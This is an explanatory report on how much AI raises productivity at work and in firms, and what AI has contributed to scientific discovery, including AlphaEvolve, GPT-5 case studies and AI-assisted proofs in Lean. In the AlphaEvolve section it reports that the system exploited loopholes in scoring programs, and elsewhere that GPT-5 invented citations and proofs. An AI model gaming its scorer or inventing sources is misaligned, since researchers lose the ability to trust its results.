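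AI also changes which tasks people do, so measuring how much faster they work can overstate the gain. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more *value* they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. If the dashboard takes one hour instead of 20, the researcher could truthfully report a twentyfold speed-up. But if it is worth only two hours' work, the researcher would not have built it by hand, and the gain is one hour, not 19.

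According to METR's *Featured Research*, the workers reported a median increase in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the increase. Seven workers claimed at least a tenfold increase. METR could check two of them against their public work, and both seemed to have overstated their gains substantially, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarises technical news.

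If people misjudged the survey question as badly as the developers misjudged their time in 2025, the error would eliminate most of the reported gain. A 1.4-fold increase in speed means 29% less time, and a twofold increase means 50% less. Adding 40 percentage points, the size of the developers' error, to each gives a range from 11% *more* time to 10% less. This is not an estimate of the true effect, since the survey asked about value and people may have become better judges of their tools.

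Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls in October 2026, users of its strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. The doubling may reflect a better model, employees' expectations of a better model, or both.

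### Do novices still gain the most?

The best-known evidence that AI helps novices most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. Workers with access resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Novices gained much more than that, and the most experienced workers gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so its suggestions could pass on the best workers' methods to novices.

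Weaker workers also gained more in Merali's translation experiment, where the largest models had roughly a hundred times the training compute of the model behind that assistant. He reports that a tenfold increase in compute saved 21% of the time for the slower half of the translators and 5% for the faster half, but he appears to have divided both savings by the same overall average time. Judging from his figures, the slower half took about ten minutes per text and the faster half about four. Relative to their own times, the savings are closer to 15% and 9%, so the slower half's percentage saving was less than twice the faster half's, rather than four times. In the image experiment, too, the people who did worst gained the most from the newer model.

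METR's second developer trial can't show whether this still holds for coding agents, because its participants had a median of ten years' experience. The pattern may weaken. A new customer support worker could send a suggested reply unchanged and learn from it. But someone who asks a coding agent to write a whole program has to specify what the program should do and judge whether the result is sound, and experienced developers are usually better at both.

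## How much of the gain on single tasks reaches firms and the economy?

Most trials measure how much faster people finish one task. But a job contains many tasks, and if AI speeds up only some of them, the others limit the overall gain.

Suppose a share *s* of the hours in a job goes into tasks that AI speeds up by a factor *f*, and everything else takes as long as before. The speed of the whole job then rises by a factor of

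1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

If AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 73% of the original time, so the worker can do 1.37 times as much work in the same time. Making those tasks a hundred times faster raises this only to 1.42, and doing them instantly raises it to 1.43. Speeding up a larger part of the job helps far more. If AI made 60% of it ten times faster, the worker could do 2.17 times as much.

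The manager who needed an hour to summarise a contract by hand now needs 35 minutes with this year's model. If her firm spends eight hours in total on each contract, the 25 minutes she saves are about 5% of that time. The firm saves less if her faster summaries create extra work for her colleagues.

### One weak step

The formula measures time but does not account for quality. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers products that a mistake in any one task can ruin. The theory is named after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components.

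In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* tasks. The quality *q* of a task is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone has done it. Expected output is

*E*(*y*) = *K*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

Here *K* is capital, *α* sets how much extra capital adds, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly. The qualities multiply, so a product that takes ten tasks, each done at 95% quality, keeps 60% of its full value. If AI raises one task to 100%, the product keeps 63%. If AI does one task at 50% quality, the product keeps only 32%, and doing that task faster doesn't help. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a chain of tasks, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

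He also considers products made in stages, where a late mistake wastes more work than an early one. Rembrandt, for example, had assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, and he added the face and hands himself. For the same reason, we might expect firms to give AI the first draft and keep people on the final approval. The amount those people can review would then limit how much the firm can finish.

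The same multiplication can make automation more valuable than the formula for time suggests. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that a worker has a fixed amount of time, and that the quality of each task depends on how much time they spend on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

For example, suppose a lawyer divides ten hours equally among five essential tasks and does each at 80% quality, so the work keeps 33% of its full value. A machine then takes over document review, also at 80% quality. If the lawyer uses the two freed hours to raise the other four tasks to 88%, the work keeps 48% of its full value. That is almost half as much again, even though the machine reviews documents no better than the lawyer did. The machine would still help a little at 60% quality, but at 50% it would make the result worse.

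Automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable, even if the machines improve smoothly. A long period with little effect could therefore end suddenly.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies this to Dario Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. By the formula for time, each person could then do up to ten times as much. If clients don't want ten times as much legal work, law firms will need fewer lawyers. Output per hour in law rises either way, but total output in the economy may not rise much unless the lawyers who leave find other productive work.

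### A company that doubled its code changes

Software is the best place to follow a gain from one step to the next because programmers' tools record nearly everything. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before someone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months.

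*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

Not all of this is due to AI, since other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest grew with use. The second part is less certain, because having more work to do may lead productive developers to use AI more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption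 of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers submitted more new features and even more bug fixes, though some of those fixes may have repaired bugs that AI introduced.

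Human review didn't keep up with the company's total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Multiplying share by volume shows that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

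So the company got around its bottleneck mostly by asking less of its human reviewers. Whether that was a good decision depends on whether their approval had been keeping out defects that will now surface later. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, but the reversal rate doesn't measure security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain.

At this company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. They also measured only code changes, not whether the company sold more software or its customers got more out of it.

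### From lines of code to finished apps

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains from AI coding tools further beyond single tasks. They combined public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task on their own.

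To estimate a tool's effect, the researchers matched each developer who adopted it with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
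| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The often-quoted 180% increase in coding activity is an increase in commits, and it came with only 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program that users can install. Better tools still had a larger effect on releases than autocomplete alone, which raised them by 10%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. Their model describes how easily AI output and human effort can replace each other by an *elasticity of substitution*. An elasticity of zero means that neither can replace the other at all, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that. If code *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, output at one stage is

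*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. (The equal weights are for illustration.)

The elasticity describes the pattern well, but Demirer and colleagues estimated it from that pattern, so it isn't independent evidence that people cause it. Some of the shrinkage may come from the measures. AI can write long code where a few lines would do, which inflates the first row of the table. A team that releases a version every month can also put twice as many features into each one without releasing more often, so the true gain in finished software could be larger than 30%. On the other hand, comparing developers with those of a year earlier counts anything else that raised activity in between as an effect of AI.

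An earlier study found an even weaker link between the share of code that AI writes and the increase in programmers' output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%. If writing those functions had taken 29% of programmers' working time and AI had cut that time to zero, output would have risen by 41%.

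Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software, tracking new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025 the number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

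The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer than three months to find the good ones. People also have limited time for apps. But the app-store data leave out improvements to existing apps and the software that companies write for themselves and other businesses. That would exclude most of the code at the company He and colleagues studied, and much of AI's value in software could come from this uncounted work.

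### What executives report

Few such records exist outside software, so economists have asked company executives instead. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. They conducted the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

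Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of the firms used AI. But according to the trade publication People Matters, 89% of firms reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

This is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed most firms, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero. A typical executive who uses AI uses it for about an hour and a half a week. If the staff use it equally little, they spend under 4% of a 40-hour week on it. Even a 25% gain in those hours would raise the firm's productivity by less than 1%, which an executive could easily miss among changes in prices, staff and orders. The three years also include a long period when the tools were much weaker. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output did not come close to doubling until April 2026, after the survey had ended.

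More productive firms also use AI more, which makes comparisons between firms hard to interpret. AI may have made them more productive, or well-run firms may adopt new tools sooner. Productive firms may also have more to gain from AI, because in Kremer's model a better summary or program is worth more to a firm that does everything else well.

Over the next three years, the same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain they predict would therefore come from employing fewer people. Employees instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither group has a track record that shows whose forecast is more reliable, though executives do decide how many people to hire.

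### What spending on AI measures

Rising revenue at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that these surveys miss something. Businesses are unlikely to keep paying for a useless product, but revenue measures what customers pay, and they may gain much more or much less. Someone who solves an expensive problem with a $20 subscription gains far more than $20, while a company that buys AI for every employee in the hope of finding a use for it may gain nothing.

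*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant Peck interviewed, says that at almost every company, individuals have reported gains that don't appear in the company's results.

National accounts treat spending on AI by firms and by consumers differently. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI services, that counts as output for the AI developer and as a cost for the law firm. If the law firm then does the same work for its clients with the same staff, the extra cost cancels the developer's extra output, and GDP doesn't rise. Consumer spending on chatbots counts towards GDP directly, though it may replace spending on something else.

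At the company that doubled its pull requests, spending on AI grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. The money may still have been well spent. Even if the agent accounted for only half of the roughly 18 additional pull requests per developer each month, each of those would have cost about $90 in additional spending, which is cheap if it saved a programmer several hours.

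Profits are closer to what firms gain, but they can also mislead. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has had no financial payoff for US companies outside the technology sector. He points out that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat for S&P 500 companies other than the seven big technology firms known as the Magnificent Seven. These flat figures rule out a very large gain for those companies but not a modest one. Margins might have fallen without AI, and competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. If every accountant becomes 10% faster and cuts prices to match, customers benefit while the accountants' margins stay the same.

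### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before it raises it. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after the shape of the line.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million in services a year. It assigns ten employees to spend a year cleaning up its data and redesigning its work around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured output per employee falls by 10%. Most of the value the ten created doesn't count as output, because the firm hasn't sold it and accountants don't record it as an investment. If all 100 employees produce $12 million the next year, measured productivity jumps by 33%, although the firm is only 20% more productive than before the project. The statistics would understate productivity growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

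Electrification is the usual precedent. Early on, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work. Peck notes that electricity took decades to transform factories. Computers followed a similar course, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

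AI has spread faster than these technologies. Appel and colleagues write that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most US homes. In two years, AI reached a level of use that took the internet around five. Most people already have the computers and connections that AI needs, so they can start using it immediately. But this doesn't make redesigning a firm quicker. Appel and colleagues' analysis of business use suggests that some companies will first have to do expensive work on their data to give the models the right context.

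Reorganisation can also stall for reasons other than data. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies worried about legal liability were stopping their AI projects. Banks, for instance, fear having to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want. Hornby also thinks almost every company needs a major transformation, which is the service his firm sells. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic also names resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth. Like OpenAI's account of a capability overhang, this explanation suits the company selling the AI.

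The J-curve is a reasonable explanation of weak early results, but it is too easily used as an excuse, because productivity would also be flat if AI did very little. There is also little sign of the dip it predicts, since most executives reported no effect in either direction.

### Small, wasted, late or uncounted

In November 2026, Peck reported that AI was not yet clearly visible in overall productivity figures. Narayanan cites an estimated gain of less than one percentage point, but that estimate assumes that all the time saved turns into output, so it is consistent with Peck's report.

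Even a real gain of that size would be hard to find in national data, because US productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for other reasons. The 0.8% rise in output that the executives forecast over three years would be similarly hard to detect. If that forecast held for the whole economy, the yearly gain would be about two or three times what Acemoglu expects, but tiny compared with the growth that Amodei thinks possible.

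The gain may look so small for at least three reasons besides a delay while firms reorganise. The first is that it really is small, because AI helps with too few hours of work. If AI makes 5% of hours twice as productive, the formula for partial speed-ups gives an overall gain of under 3%, so a small measured gain would be expected. Detailed records of working time would test this explanation better than surveys of how many firms use AI.

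Checking and correcting AI's work may also use up much of the time it saves. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, after adjusting for their size. But they didn't need more rounds of revision, so waiting for reviewers seems a bigger problem than repairing bad code. If unreliability is the main obstacle in other jobs, firms should see gains soon after switching to a more reliable model, without reorganising anything. They could test this by comparing the hours spent on checking before and after the switch.

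Finally, the gains may be real but missing from the statistics. If a doctor uses AI to give better advice in the same appointment, or someone gets free help with a tax form, GDP may not change. Researchers could look for such gains by measuring the quality of services directly, or by asking how much people would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. Demirer and colleagues' app data provide some evidence against a large hidden benefit, at least from new consumer software, since hardly anyone used much of it.

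The best test of a delay would be an experiment inside a large company. The company could give some teams AI tools alone, others the tools plus time and authority to redesign how they work, and the rest neither. Researchers would then have to track the products or services the teams finish for a year or two, since the developers studied by He and colleagues needed about nine months of AI use to double their output. If only the teams that redesigned their work pulled ahead, the J-curve would be a good explanation for today's weak figures. If the teams with tools alone did just as well, firms would have much less reason to pay for a reorganisation.

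## What has AI contributed to scientific discovery?

An unreliable model can still contribute to science if someone can tell which of its results are right. But people use the word "discovery" for several things. An AI can find a result that someone has already published. It can predict the answer to a well-defined question, such as the shape of a protein. It can search many candidates for one with a high score, or prove a statement that people have asked it to prove. It can also choose a question that turns out to be worth asking. To judge a claim of discovery, we need to know who chose the problem, who checked the result and what was new.

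### Finding known results

In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, objected. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published research that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

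Erdős had posed the problems and other mathematicians had already solved them, so AI's only new contribution was to link the problems to existing papers. Such links are still useful, especially where different fields use different words for the same thing. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of literature search AI's most immediate benefit to mathematics. But a correct answer looks the same whether a model derived it or found it, so somebody has to search the literature before calling it new.

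### Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

Decades before AlphaFold, biologists had chosen the problem of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence and had built an unusually good test for it. Every two years, the CASP competition gives teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. John Jumper and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that AlphaFold's median backbone error in the 2020 round was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom,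 compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had studied experimentally, eventually more than 200 million of them. DeepMind's John Jumper and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker. Nobody has checked most of the individual predictions, but biologists trust them because AlphaFold did well on the tested ones and attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later found that even very confident predictions sometimes disagreed with experimental data, and recommended treating predictions as hypotheses.

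### Searching with an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. It works in a loop:

1. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores results.
2. A language model sees some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and proposes changes.
3. A computer runs each changed program, and the scorer rates the result.
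4. The system keeps programs that score well, along with some that differ from them, and uses them in the next round of prompts.

The loop can work even if most proposals are useless, because the scorer discards those automatically. It also builds on partial successes instead of starting over each time. Suppose setting a record requires five separate improvements, and each proposal has a 1% chance of containing the next one. A single proposal has a one in ten billion chance of containing all five. If the system keeps each improvement it finds, it needs about 500 proposals on average.

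DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems chosen by people. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. People usually compare this with Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, as does one that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968. But Winograd's method relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. It therefore can't multiply large matrices by treating each as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones, whereas AlphaEvolve's method can. Counting multiplications and checking the answer would not have been enough to distinguish the two methods.

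If a scoring program is loosely written, an AI system can also score well without solving the problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it exploited loopholes in the scoring programs they had written. Many other problems have no useful score. A proof with one false step may be nowhere near a correct one, so scoring it at 90% would be misleading.

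### The GPT-5 case studies

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and colleagues inside and outside the company, collects cases from mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. In every case, scientists chose the question and judged the answer.

In several cases, researchers deliberately tested AI on problems that people had already solved. Bubeck gave GPT-5 the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function. The paper proved a property for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* describes how sharply the function can curve. GPT-5 extended the proof to 1.5/*L*, but the paper's human authors had already reached 1.75/*L*, the best possible value, in a second version. In a physics case, GPT-5 first answered wrongly that the equations for a black hole had no hidden symmetries. After a simpler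 warm-up problem, it found the symmetries that the physicist Alex Lupsasca already knew about.

Given a chart from an unpublished experiment on immune cells, GPT-5 suggested why the cells had changed and proposed an experiment to test that explanation. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz and his team had spent months on the question. Their own experiments supported GPT-5's explanation, which would otherwise have been only plausible.

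The collection also reports four new mathematical results, including one on an Erdős problem, for which GPT-5 supplied an idea that two mathematicians needed to finish their proof. In another case, which the paper calls a cautionary tale, GPT-5 produced a correct proof about codes but did not mention that the argument was already in the literature, as the researchers later learned. Bubeck and colleagues warn that GPT-5 can invent citations, mechanisms and proofs, and that it can follow an unproductive idea until an expert stops it. The collection's examples are selected successes, so they show what GPT-5 could do with expert help but not how often it wasted experts' time.

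### Open problems in 2026

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds, because Epoch chose its 68 open problems in advance and counts the failures too. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. Those attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per solution. This may be a good price for solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, but nobody knew beforehand which five problems the model would solve.

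OpenAI's biggest mathematical claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each solution. The institute accepts either a proof that such a breakdown never happens or an example in which it does, and the example may include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

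On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company started work after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It gave all the open ones to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, and it did so 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into code that a computer could check. Bubeck put the cost of the computing at several million dollars.

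People therefore chose the problem and influenced the search, though they don't seem to have supplied the proof. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions, layer by layer, into one that breaks down. Their combined solution needed a force that wasn't smooth, but the prize rules require a smooth one. The AI's contribution appears to be making the force smooth.

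Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned little from its 166 dense pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Learning little from a result matters more in mathematics than it might elsewhere, because a singularity in idealised equations has no immediate practical use, and much of the value mathematicians hoped for was in new methods for understanding fluids.

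### What a Lean proof guarantees

OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no relevant bug, the statement at the top of the file follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands it.

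According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposed four questions about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

A person has to check that a conjecture written in the proof assistant Lean matches the intended one. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 unless the user specifies another type of number. Someone who overlooks this could write a different conjecture that is much easier to prove, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

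The fourth question has also come up in practice. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Lean's developers said they pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, as quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits used another bug to make a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Mathematicians now check important results with several kernels written by different people, since a false proof is unlikely to pass all of them.

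A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. To show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, they wrote a false proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The Lean proof was valid, but only because the model had used the correct factors without saying so.

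Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is a weaker claim, and its proof is different. They accept that the Lean code supports the theorem and don't say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that readers who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas can't rely on Lean to have checked what they are reading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

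### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most thorough checking so far followed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to a known estimate.

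Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas where he said he was not yet an expert, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Someone without his training might not have known what to ask the model to work on, but Alpöge could not have checked the finished argument by reading it.

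Within a day, volunteers had answered all four of Buzzard's questions. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent kernels accepted it. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this shorter version also passed all his checks.

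The proof took a day to check, but nobody could read it, and understanding it is taking much longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with help from three AI systems, is already 265 pages long but still assumes thirteen statements without proving them outright. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Masullo had shared his work with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement, and although people can read his proof, they haven't finished checking it.

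### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers roughly one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a result that OpenAI published. This rate can't be compared directly with Astra's results on the Erdős set, because the model was different and OpenAI has not released the problems it failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has called on the company to publish them.

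About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts. The final error rate will probably be higher, since few people can have read the rest closely by then. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistakes, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that its own audit found them.

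An OpenAI manuscript claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis settled the claim, which follows from the hypothesis. But that proof does not show that the manuscript's argument works, and a new argument would be the main reason to read the manuscript now.

The release may also contain the first signs of an AI choosing its own research questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Even if they are right, the questions may not be good ones. A good question leads other people to new work, but it takes years to find out whether a question does this, and no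 program can score it in the meantime. The closest measured result is discouraging. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

By early December 2026, independent checking of the main claims stood as follows.

| Claim | What outsiders have checked | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Mathematicians accept the Lean proof of the theorem | Whether the written proof is correct throughout |
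| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Uneven; about 42% of main results have Lean proofs | Most of the rest, and the prompts are unpublished |
| Existence half of the Yang–Mills problem (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code fits the problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has kept private |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | The statement and the full Lean proof, with several kernels | A complete explanation that people can read |
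| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November) | No outside check reported in the first days | Release of a numerical certificate the proof depends on |

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the prize problem asks for a proof that it is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only that the theory is mathematically sound. The physicists on the committee said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

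The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The rules allow time to find out what the proof means and who deserves credit, though they seem slow for a proof that several proof-checking kernels accepted within days.

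### Who discovered the enzyme system?

It can be harder to establish who deserves credit for a discovery than whether it is correct. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things). A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

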